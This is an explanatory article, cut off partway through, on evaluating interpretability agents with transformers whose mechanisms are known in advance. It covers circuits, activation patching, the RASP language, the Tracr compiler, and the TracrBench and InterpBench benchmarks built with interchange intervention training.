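# Testing interpretability agents on networks and functions whose mechanisms are known

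## What does it mean to know a network's mechanism in advance?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network as well as its outputs, and they have mostly done this by hand, one behaviour at a time, which is slow. In recent years, several groups have given part of this work to interpretability agents, which are language models that choose experiments on another model or function, run them using tools, and write an explanation of how it works.

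An interpretability agent's explanation of a trained network is hard to check, because for most such networks nobody knows the true mechanism. One response is to test the agents on networks and functions whose mechanism is known by construction, meaning that somebody specified it before the network or function existed. What that knowledge includes depends on how a transformer works and how researchers experiment on one.

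### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors start off the residual stream, a running record with one entry for every position in the sequence. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which read from the stream and add their results to it. If h is the content of the stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

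h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original vectors plus everything that heads and MLPs have written so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additivity as central, because it lets researchers divide a computation into the contributions of separate components. (A component is one attention head or one MLP layer.) Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe the stream as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

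Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights that sum to one over the positions it can attend to, then writes a weighted average of what it read there. An MLP applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately.

Lindner and colleagues' main example, a toy task called frac_prevs, shows how the parts combine. At each position, the network must output the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, so the input c, x, a should give 0, 1/2, 1/3. The network needs only two components. An MLP marks each position with 1 if its token is x and 0 otherwise. An attention head in the next layer then averages the marks by attending equally to all positions up to the current one. At the third position, it averages 0, 1 and 0 to get 1/3.

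### Circuits and interventions

Those two components and the connection between them are the circuit for the task. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. In a large language model, it is usually a small part of a network that also does many other things. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the network, overwrite a component's output, let the computation continue and measure what changes.

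In ablation the replacement is zero, an average or another fixed value, and the aim is to see what the model loses. Setting the MLP's output to zero in the network just described leaves the head with no marks to average, so the answer is 0 at every position. Activation patching instead inserts the output that the same component produced on a different input. If one runs the network on c, x, a but gives the MLP's second position the output it had on c, c, a, the answer should change from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 0, 0, 0. The effect of a replacement is a subtraction:

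effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

Here M is any number one can read off the output. If M is the fraction at the last position, patching the MLP has an effect of 1/3 − 0 = 1/3. Ablation shows that the component matters. Patching can also show what information it carries, because the two inputs differ in only one known way.

Faithfulness is a property of the whole circuit. It measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's outputs when everything outside it is replaced. In a larger network trained on frac_prevs, one would replace every component except the MLP and the averaging head, and a faithful circuit would still give 0, 1/2, 1/3. Some researchers also require that removing the circuit should damage the behaviour. Circuits in trained networks rarely pass this test cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation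 in a behaviour, and they name redundant pathways as one of the difficulties. The result also depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that the many ways to ablate a network each yield different results.

### Localisation and explanation

Faithfulness is a measure of localisation, the work of finding which components and connections belong to a circuit. Software already does much of this. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), for instance, works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and discarding it if the result changes by less than a chosen threshold. For frac_prevs, a successful search would return a short list that includes an MLP and an attention head.

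Explanation starts from that list of components and says what each one computes and what the whole circuit does. In frac_prevs, for example, an MLP marks the x's, a head averages the marks, and together they produce a running fraction. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) argue that automation has made localisation much more efficient while explanation remains largely manual, and they ask agents to take over explanation. A good score on either task is not evidence of success on the other. Somebody could find the right two components in frac_prevs, wrongly claim that the head picks out the most recent x, and still have a circuit with perfect faithfulness, because the faithfulness test does not depend on the claim.

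How much an explanation can establish also depends on the investigator's access to the network. With black-box access, an investigator can only query inputs and outputs, while white-box access also allows inspecting and changing internal activations and weights, as ablation and patching require. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models may behave identically while relying on radically different internal mechanisms. For example, one network could compute frac_prevs by averaging the marks, and another by counting the x's and dividing by the number of tokens. Both would always give the right fraction, so no set of inputs and outputs would distinguish them.

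White-box access does not guarantee a better explanation, though. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents had to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than a baseline given only transcripts.

### What an agent does

Khan and colleagues built a white-box agent called HyVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain") and recorded its work on the MLP in a frac_prevs network. In this run, HyVE ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had a list of the circuit's components and some example inputs with their outputs, but no description of the task.

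The agent first wrote code to collect the MLP's output vectors for the tokens x, a, b and c, and compared them. The vector for x was about 2.65 away from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 from each other. The agent then hypothesized that the MLP detects whether a token is x and writes the same signal regardless of that token's position in the sequence.

So far this was only a correlation, since a component can respond to x without any later component using the response. The agent tested its hypothesis with activation patching, replacing the MLP's output for x with its output for c, and then doing the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, close to a complete switch, so the agent accepted the hypothesis. If the test had failed, the agent would have proposed another hypothesis, taking the refuted one into account, with a limit of three hypotheses per component.

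Other agents run the loop differently. The agent built for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) writes down three to five rival hypotheses in each round before choosing its next experiments. The agent introduced in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) has only black-box access, so it experiments by choosing inputs. Given an unknown function on country names, it might try Japan, Mexico and Peru, and revise its guess based on the outputs.

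### The grading problem

We can be confident that HyVE was right about the MLP because a short program, written before the network existed, specified that role for it. No such program exists for a circuit learned through ordinary training. An agent may write a fluent and plausible explanation of the circuit, but there is no known answer to check it against.

One substitute for a known mechanism is an explanation that human experts have already published, which researchers can compare with the agent's. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuit analyses and concluded that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that a language model may reproduce them from memory without discovering anything.

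Careful experts' explanations can also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. An agent graded against the 2023 explanation would probably have lost marks for giving the 2025 one.

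An explanation can also be tested without experts, by checking whether it correctly predicts the results of interventions. This is better than relying on experts, and it is the central evidence in many papers on circuits. But Gupta and colleagues note that several competing versions of the test exist. Finding out which version separates true circuits from false ones would require trying them on networks whose true circuits are already known, and those of the models people care about are not. This is why researchers are interested in building networks with known circuits.

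### Three kinds of answer key

The test cases differ in how much their makers fixed in advance.

| Test case | Input-output rule | Role of each component | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic function (Schwettmann and colleagues) | Specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Semi-synthetic transformer (Gupta and colleagues) | Specified | Specified | Found by training |
| Compiled transformer (Lindner and colleagues) | Specified | Specified | Specified |

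For a synthetic function, only the written rule is known in advance. One function in FIND, a suite made by Schwettmann and colleagues, maps each country to its capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". A correct description has to state both the rule and its exception. This tests whether an agent picks revealing inputs and notices where a pattern breaks, which any interpretability work requires, but it cannot test whether the agent understands a mechanism. Some FIND functions run on Vicuna-13B, a language model instructed to apply the rule, so the rule is known but the mechanism that carries it out is as obscure as that of any other language model.

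At the other extreme, a compiler sets every weight of a transformer. The source is a program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns the program into a working network without any training. The answer key then covers every weight, but the network is less realistic. Gupta and colleagues object that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero. A method could probably do well on them by finding the nonzero parts.

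Compiled transformers also lack superposition. A network with superposition represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this token is x") than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated features, which makes its role hard to identify. Tracr avoids this by giving every variable in the program a separate set of dimensions. Many researchers believe that superposition is common in large language models, although Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis there.

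Semi-synthetic transformers are a compromise between compiled networks and ordinary trained ones. To build the InterpBench collection, Gupta and colleagues mostly took circuits from compiled transformers and decided in advance which component of a new network would play which role. They then trained the new network by gradient descent until the chosen components played those roles and changes to the others no longer altered the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network. The MLP that HyVE examined belongs to one of these networks. The answer key records that the MLP marks the x's, but not which direction in the residual stream carries the mark or which neurons produce it, because training determined both. Each network performs a single task and, according to InterpBench, has too few features to show superposition.

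Built circuits also tend to be smaller than learned ones. The 84 semi-synthetic circuits on which Khan and colleagues test agents average just under two components each, while a well-known learned circuit in GPT-2 small, which identifies who received something in a sentence, has 26 attention heads. Khan and colleagues call their circuits smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many natural ones. If an agent cannot explain two components whose roles come from a ten-line program, there is little reason to trust it with 26 that nobody designed. If it succeeds, you can't tell from the score whether it is generally good at experimenting or relied on features that only built networks have. All of these test cases therefore leave open whether a good score on built mechanisms predicts good explanations of learned ones.

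## How is a program compiled into a transformer?

A compiled transformer starts as a program in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP as a way to reason about what transformers can compute, much as finite automata had helped researchers reason about recurrent networks. The paper shows how to work out the number of attention heads and layers a program needs, but doesn't cover how to set the weights. Two years later, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which generates the weights from the program.

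### The operations of RASP

A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The programmer builds everything else from these two sequences, and every sequence, including the output, has the same length as the input.

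Elementwise operations change the value at each position independently of the other positions. On "hello", 3 × `indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. They can also combine two sequences position by position, for example by adding them. Elementwise operations correspond to MLPs, and RASP allows almost any of them because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function.

Moving information between positions takes a pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. The first compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and returns a table of true and false values, with one row per query and one column per key:

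S[i][j] = p(key j, query i)

Here p is a comparison such as "equals" or "is at most". `aggregate` then takes this table and a sequence of values. For each row, it averages the values whose columns are true. If a row is true, true, false and the values are 10, 20 and 30, the output for that row is 15. If no entry in a row is true, the output is 0 by default.

For example, a program can reverse the word "hey" with `select` and `aggregate`. Each position needs the token from the mirrored position, so `select` compares the indices 0, 1, 2 with the sequence 2, 1, 0 and marks where they are equal. The resulting matrix has one true value per row. `aggregate` averages the selected tokens in each row, and since there is only one, it copies that token and returns y, e, h.

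The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the true values in each row. If the program selects every position that holds the same letter as the current one, the widths for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs. Counting also lets a program sort without a loop. For each number in a list without duplicates, the program counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, starting from 0. For 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0, 1. A second selection then moves each number to its place.

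RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the query at the first position and the key at the second. Weiss and colleagues imposed these restrictions so that nobody could write a RASP program that a transformer couldn't run.

### From program to graph

Written in RASP, frac_prevs takes three lines:

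```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line produces the marks. The second makes each position select itself and every position before it, and the third averages the marks over those positions.

Tracr turns a program like this into weights in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph, where each node is an operation and each arrow shows one operation's result feeding into another. In frac_prevs, `tokens` feeds into `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed into the output.

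Next, the compiler lists every value that each variable could take. It can do this because the programmer has fixed the vocabulary and the maximum input length. `is_x` can only be 0 or 1, and with at most three tokens, the output can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

The compiler needs these lists because a variable can be stored in two ways. A categorical variable with k possible values gets k dimensions of the residual stream. The dimension for the current value contains 1 and the others contain 0, which is called a one-hot vector. A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which contains the number itself. The programmer's choice between them matters because Tracr's attention heads can only compare categorical variables, while averages only make sense for numbers. The average of a one-hot "a" and a one-hot "c", for example, would be half of each letter. In `frac_prevs`, the tokens and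 indices are therefore categorical, while `is_x` and the output are numerical.

### From graph to weights

In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately, using a library of MLP and attention blocks that Lindner and colleagues designed by hand. Elementwise operations become MLPs. If the input and output are categorical, the MLP is a lookup table, and an operation on two variables needs an entry for every pair of values. If the input and output are numerical, the MLP finds which of many small intervals the input falls in and outputs the value for that interval. The MLP for `is_x` could be a single neuron that reads the dimension for the token x and writes to the dimension for `is_x`.

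Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. A head has two jobs, and a separate matrix does each. The matrix W_QK determines where each position attends, and W_OV determines what the head copies from there. If q is the content of the stream at the position doing the attending and k is the content at another position, then

score = q · W_QK · k

and a function called softmax turns the scores for one position into weights that sum to one. Tracr fills W_QK with the truth table of the comparison. For frac_prevs, the entry for query index 2 and key index 0 is 1, because 0 ≤ 2, and the entry for query index 0 and key index 2 is 0. W_OV reads the `is_x` dimension and writes to the output dimension.

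Softmax causes two difficulties. First, it never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies all scores by 100. A selected position then outweighs an unselected one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, and the unselected one contributes nothing measurable. Second, softmax weights must sum to one, but a row in RASP may select nothing. Tracr therefore puts a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front of every input and gives it a score of 50. BOS gets practically no weight if the head selects any real token, but nearly all of it if the head selects none, so it acts as a neutral default. Lindner and colleagues note that trained models sometimes do something similar.

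BOS also makes counting possible. To compile `selector_width`, Tracr raises the score of BOS to that of a selected position and has the head read a 1 at BOS and a 0 everywhere else. If the head selects w positions, it outputs

x = 1/(1 + w)

and the next MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. With three selected positions the head writes 1/4, which the MLP turns into 3.

The fourth step assigns these blocks to layers. Every block has to come after the blocks it depends on, and attention and MLPs have to alternate. Tracr measures the longest path from the input to each node and then tries to merge blocks that can run in parallel. The result is always correct, but sometimes has more layers than necessary. In frac_prevs, the head uses the marks that the MLP computes, so it has to come after the MLP. Since each layer begins with attention, the network has to have two layers, and the first attention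 block and the second MLP do nothing.

In the fifth step, Tracr assigns each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which stay reserved for it throughout the network. In Lindner and colleagues' version of frac_prevs, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including each token's identity and position and a constant 1 used to add biases. The other two hold `is_x` and the output.

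Up to this point, the model is represented in Craft, an intermediate language in which each dimension has a label such as `tokens:x`. The sixth step converts it into the weight matrices of a standard transformer. Researchers can still use the labels to tell what every dimension of the finished network means.

### The compiled program at work

For the input c, x, a, the four blocks of the network do the following:

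| Block | Line of the program | Written at c, x, a |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | None | Nothing |
| Layer 1 MLP | `is_x` | 0, 1, 0 |
| Layer 2 attention | `prevs` and `frac_prevs` | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Layer 2 MLP | None | Nothing |

The attention head in the second layer carries out two lines at once, because a selection does nothing until something uses it. Its weights are as follows, with one row for each position that attends:

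| Attending from | BOS | c | x | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The zeros and fractions are rounded. In the last row, for instance, the true weight on BOS is about 6 × 10⁻²³. Multiplying the last row by the marks gives 1/3, the output at a.

Such a table is a much more detailed answer key than a list of components. If the head picked out the most recent x, as in the earlier wrong explanation, the last row would have all its weight on x, and the output at a would be 1. Both predictions are wrong, and reading the program shows why.

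Compilers can also produce networks that an agent can tell apart only with white-box access. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) presents two RASP programs, compiled with Tracr, that use different mechanisms to detect an a followed immediately by a b. On all 30 sequences of a's and b's with one to four letters, the two networks gave the same output at each of the 98 positions.

### Writing enough programs

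A method can succeed on a few networks by luck, so a serious test needs many, but RASP programs are slow to write. In a typical case, like the sorting program above, the programmer has to find a way to place every element at once instead of looping over the list and swapping elements, as one would in Python.

In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked GPT-4 to write Tracr programs for 121 tasks, such as swapping the two halves of a list. A program counted as correct only if it ran without errors, agreed with an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator, and compiled into a transformer that gave the right answers on the same inputs. GPT-4 got 49 programs right, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 by hand.

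Thurnherr and Scheurer then set aside 20 of the finished programs as examples and tested several models on the other 101 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it wrote only 57 correct programs despite seeing all 20 examples and having up to five attempts at each task. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so its difficulty was with RASP rather than the algorithms, probably because its training data contained little RASP. Most of its successes were on short programs, and weighting each task by its number of RASP operations lowered its score to 0.29 out of 1.

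These models were from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later ones to improve. Language models have become much better programmers since then, so the 57 out of 101 probably doesn't reflect what they could do now. Researchers still write RASP by hand where they need precise control. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six solutions to the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the solutions sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting.

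A larger supply of programs would also reduce the problem of memorisation. TracrBench's programs are public, so an agent may have seen them in training. Generating programs at random is an easy way to get more, and researchers have done this to train models that recover programs from compiled weights. But Thurnherr and Scheurer say that random programs are often hard to understand and do not correspond to realistic algorithms.

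The number of programs in TracrBench can also be misleading, because around 40 of its tasks treat each element separately, for example by taking its sine or checking whether it is prime. The prime check is an ordinary Python function inside a single elementwise operation. Tracr compiles it by running the function on every number in the vocabulary and storing the answers in an MLP, so the resulting network has no procedure for testing whether a number is prime. An agent would be wrong to describe a search for divisors, and would have little to find beyond the lookup table. Most TracrBench programs have between 3 and 10 RASP operations, though the longest has 43.

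### What RASP and Tracr cannot express

The most serious limit is that RASP programs return definite answers. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its circuits often work by making some tokens a little more likely and others a little less. RASP can't express this, so no compiled circuit works this way.

Attention in RASP also either selects a position or ignores it, and gives all selected positions the same weight, while a trained head can attend strongly to one token and weakly to several others. This restriction rules out some useful algorithms. For example, to express the best solution they knew for checking two types of nested brackets, Weiss and colleagues had to assume an extra operation that selects the best match.

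RASP lets one join two selections with "and" or "or", but Tracr supports this only in simple cases, again because of softmax. Suppose each selection gives a score of 1 to the positions it selects, and the scores are added. A position that satisfies both conditions then gets 2, and a position that satisfies only one gets 1. This works for "and", because after the scores are multiplied by 100, softmax gives practically all the weight to the positions with 2. It fails for "or", because the positions with 1 should get as much weight as those with 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two selections use separate variables, no other choice of scores solves the problem, except for a few very limited kinds of comparison.

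One can get around this by creating a combined variable with one value for every pair of original values, but this can take many dimensions. Two variables with 10 and 20 values, for example, would need a combined variable with 200 dimensions. Lookup tables grow in the same way when an MLP combines several variables.

Tracr's networks also leave out layer normalisation, a step in nearly all language models that rescales the contents of the residual stream before a component reads them. By default, RASP also lets each position attend to later tokens, which typical language models cannot do. Tracr has a setting that forbids this, but some programs must be rewritten to use it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduces a variant called RASP-L, in which no operation can use later tokens.

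A richer language would remove some of these limits. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that one extended version of RASP can represent any transformer whose layer normalisation behaves almost linearly. But the guaranteed program grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a program too long to read is of little use as an answer key.

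### Compiled and trained weights

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. They are mostly zeros, and their matrices have unusual rank (roughly, the number of independent directions a matrix can read or write). Each variable also lies exactly along its own dimensions, so one can often work out what a compiled network does just by printing the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the dimensions to make this harder. A rotation would hide the labels but leave the algorithm just as simple.

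Training may also produce a different algorithm from the program's. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using the size that their program for each task called for. The best networks were at least 99.5% accurate on seven of the tasks, but the attention patterns fully matched the program on only one, a version of the letter-counting task. In the network that learned to reverse a word, the second layer matched the program perfectly, but the first did not. The program's first layer computes the length of the word by attending equally to every position, while the trained layer favoured the last one. The sorting program requires two layers, yet networks with only one layer reached 99% accuracy. They seem to have used the small alphabet to their advantage by counting how often each letter occurred.

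Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. On this view, compiled networks are good for testing methods, but researchers should not develop methods on them, because those methods might work only on compiled networks. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe such tests as a minimum bar, but they also point out that a method might fail on a compiled network and still be useful if it relies on some feature that only trained networks have.

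I think this exception matters less for interpretability agents than for fixed methods.

An agent can switch to another experiment when one does not suit the network, so its failure on a network this simple is harder to excuse.

### Newer compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that remove two of these limits. The first is the lack of loops. ALTA uses the same weights in every layer, so running more layers repeats a step, and the network can stop when a condition holds. One of its programs checks whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. At each layer, one more position combines its own bit with the running result from its left neighbour. For 1, 0, 1, the running results after two layers are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the number of 1s is even.

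The second is the size of lookup tables. ALTA stores only the rules that a program needs, whereas Tracr would store an entry for every combination of values. Shaw and colleagues demonstrate this on SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The variables in their program have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet the MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions, though the longest examples require up to 512 layers.

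The other limits remain. Attention is still all or nothing, there is no layer normalisation, and ALTA offers little support for numerical calculation and none for probabilities. Shaw and colleagues also warn that compiled models may not reflect learned ones, and their experiments support this. They trained transformers to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even in sequences of up to 20 digits. The networks handled somewhat longer sequences but failed when there were more 1s than in any training example. A program that counts the 1s and looks up the answer for each count would fail in the same way. The step-by-step program would handle these sequences correctly, but training did not produce it.

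Other researchers compile programs into existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, does this for arithmetic. Sah points out that Tracr assumes MLPs with biases, absolute position encodings and no normalisation, and that modern models break all three assumptions. Normalisation is a particular problem because it multiplies the numbers in the stream by a factor that is unknown at compile time and can vary more than 250-fold. Sah therefore stores a fixed reference value beside each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so later layers can recover the number from their ratio, which stays the same.

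Sah added circuits of this kind to two models with three to four billion parameters, without any training, and reports 99.17% and 100% accuracy on 1,200 six-digit problems. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a related compiler that embeds the calculations of a small trained network in extra layers of a host model. If these results hold up, a compiled circuit no longer has to sit in a stripped-down transformer. It would still be easy to spot. Sah's circuits occupy dimensions added to the model for them, and their nonzero weights make up less than 0.06% of the total.

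Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, put programs into a model's existing dimensions by training GPT-2-large to imitate the internal states of compiled transformers, instead of writing the weights directly. In a balanced-brackets task, the model was still 98.5% accurate on inputs three times as long as usual. In addition, the arithmetic task, accuracy fell from 95% on ordinary test sums to 47.8% on sums with cascading carries. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably stops representing the program's variables when inputs differ too much from the training data. Anyone who trains a circuit into a network therefore has to check that the network still uses it.

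## How can training put a known circuit into a network?

A localisation method can find the circuit in a compiled transformer by looking for components with nonzero output, because components outside the circuit output only zeros. This would not work on an ordinary trained network, where nearly every component is active, including many that have little to do with the task.

### Perfect scores on compiled networks

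The first tests of ACDC, an automatic circuit search, showed the problem. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested ACDC on five circuits, two of them in compiled transformers. One computes frac_prevs with a circuit of 10 connections, and the other reverses a list with a circuit of 15.

The score was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one makes a method gradually more lenient and plots the share of true connections it finds against the share of false ones it lets in. A method that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods: subnetwork probing (SP), which trains a mask that switches components off, and HISP, which uses gradients to rank components by importance. The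 scores depended heavily on what replaced the original activations:

| Method | frac_prevs, zeros | frac_prevs, another input | Reversal, zeros | Reversal, another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| SP | 0.829 | 0.525 | 0.801 | 0.193 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits exactly at any threshold above zero. This is expected, because components outside the circuit already output zeros, so the replacement changes nothing. When it used activations from another input instead, its score on the same network fell to 0.200. Scores can drop below 0.5 partly because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between thresholds. They also had to scramble the position information in the second input, because a component that reads only positions would otherwise have produced the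 same output on both inputs, and patching it would have had no effect.

People had found the other three circuits by hand in trained language models, and Conmy and colleagues warned that these circuits were not fully reliable as a ground truth. Gupta and colleagues later checked the best-known one, the circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, by patching each component on 10,000 sentences. Some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Patching the MLP in the first layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the ground truth used for ACDC left it out because the people who found the circuit had not studied it.

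A better test would use a network whose mechanism is known as certainly as if a compiler had built it, but in which all the components are active. Training can produce such a network if it rewards computing answers in a prescribed way as well as getting them right.

### Training on swapped activations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which can train a known circuit into a network. They wanted to help networks generalise better by building in human knowledge, and tried the method on tasks with images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences. IIT needs a program that solves the task and an alignment, chosen by people, that assigns each variable of the program to some part of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*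 (2025), which uses IIT to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different alignments can give different results.

An interchange intervention applies activation patching to both the network and the program, using two inputs called the base and the source. The network runs on the base, but with one component's output replaced by its output on the source. The program also runs on the base, with the matching variable set to its value on the source. If the network works like the program, the two results agree.

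A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a network can be right on every input and still fail this test. The network computes "a and b", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. That gives the correct answer for all four inputs. The program has the variables V₁ = a and V₂ = b, and the alignment assigns V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂.

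Suppose we swap the first variable, with a = 0, b = 1 as the base and a = 1, b = 0 as the source. In the program, V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ remains 1, so the result is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ remains 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the result is "false". The network and program disagree in this way on six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable). The interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which they agree, is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%.

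IIT treats the program's result after the swap as the correct answer and uses gradient descent to adjust the network's weights so that its output moves towards that answer. In this example, one update was enough to make the network match the program on all 32 swaps. The update raised one weight from 0.45 to about 0.50 and another from 0.5 to about 0.55, and changed others slightly.

In general, the loss for one swap is

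L_IIT = Loss(P(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s))

where P is the program, N the network, b the base and s the source. V is a variable, Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to it, and the arrow means "takes the value it has on". Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that swapping a variable in the program and swapping its counterpart in the network always have the same effect.

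### The strict version

The guarantee covers only the parts of the network that appear in the alignment. IIT never patches the remaining components, so they can take part in the computation without affecting the loss.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 using only the first of its three components. Suppose the first component writes 3x + 2, while the other two write x and −x. The output is always correct because the extra terms cancel, and swapping the first component also gives the correct result, so IIT would leave the network unchanged. But patching the second component alone would change the output, so a localisation method could reasonably include it in the circuit, and this would count as a mistake under the answer key.

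Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed for InterpBench, adds a loss for these components:

L_strict = Loss(y, N(b; U ← s))

Here U is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct answer for the base. Patching such a component should make no difference, so the target remains the ordinary answer. A third loss makes sure that the network still does the task when nobody interferes:

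L_behaviour = Loss(y, N(b))

One training step for frac_prevs goes as follows. The circuit is again the marking MLP in layer 1 and the averaging head in layer 2, but the new network also has extra heads that the program does not need. Let the base be c, x, a, for which the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, and let the source be x, c, x, for which it is 1, 1/2, 2/3. The network's outputs in this table are invented, to show what a half-trained network might do:

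| Loss | Component patched | Target | Network's output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | Layer 1 MLP | 1, 1/2, 2/3 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.039 |
| Strictness | A spare head in layer 2 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.013 |
| Behaviour | None | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 0, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.001 |

For the IIT loss, the program replaces its marks 0, 1, 0 with the source's marks 1, 0, 1 and averages those, so the target is the source's answer although the network's input is the base. The half-trained network's output moves only part of the way to that target, which suggests that some information about the x's still reaches the output by another route. For the strictness loss, the target is the base's answer, and the network's output differs from it because the spare head affects the output.

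The original algorithm updates the network's weights by gradient descent after computing each of the three losses, then moves on to new pairs of inputs. Gupta and colleagues gave the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task, and the other two losses a weight of 1. For frac_prevs the weight was 10, so the strictness error in the table would count as 0.13, more than the other two combined. They trained each of their main networks until it passed every swap in a separate validation set, inside and outside the circuit. This usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor.

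### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench, first released in July 2024, has grown to 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them from RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. One task, removing consecutive duplicates, is on the lists of both older and newer networks, so there seem to be 84 distinct RASP tasks. Khan and colleagues' tests also include 84 circuits.

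Gupta and colleagues built each network as a larger version of the compiled transformer. Compiled transformers usually have one or two attention heads per layer, and the new networks have up to four, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. They matched each MLP in the compiled transformer to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

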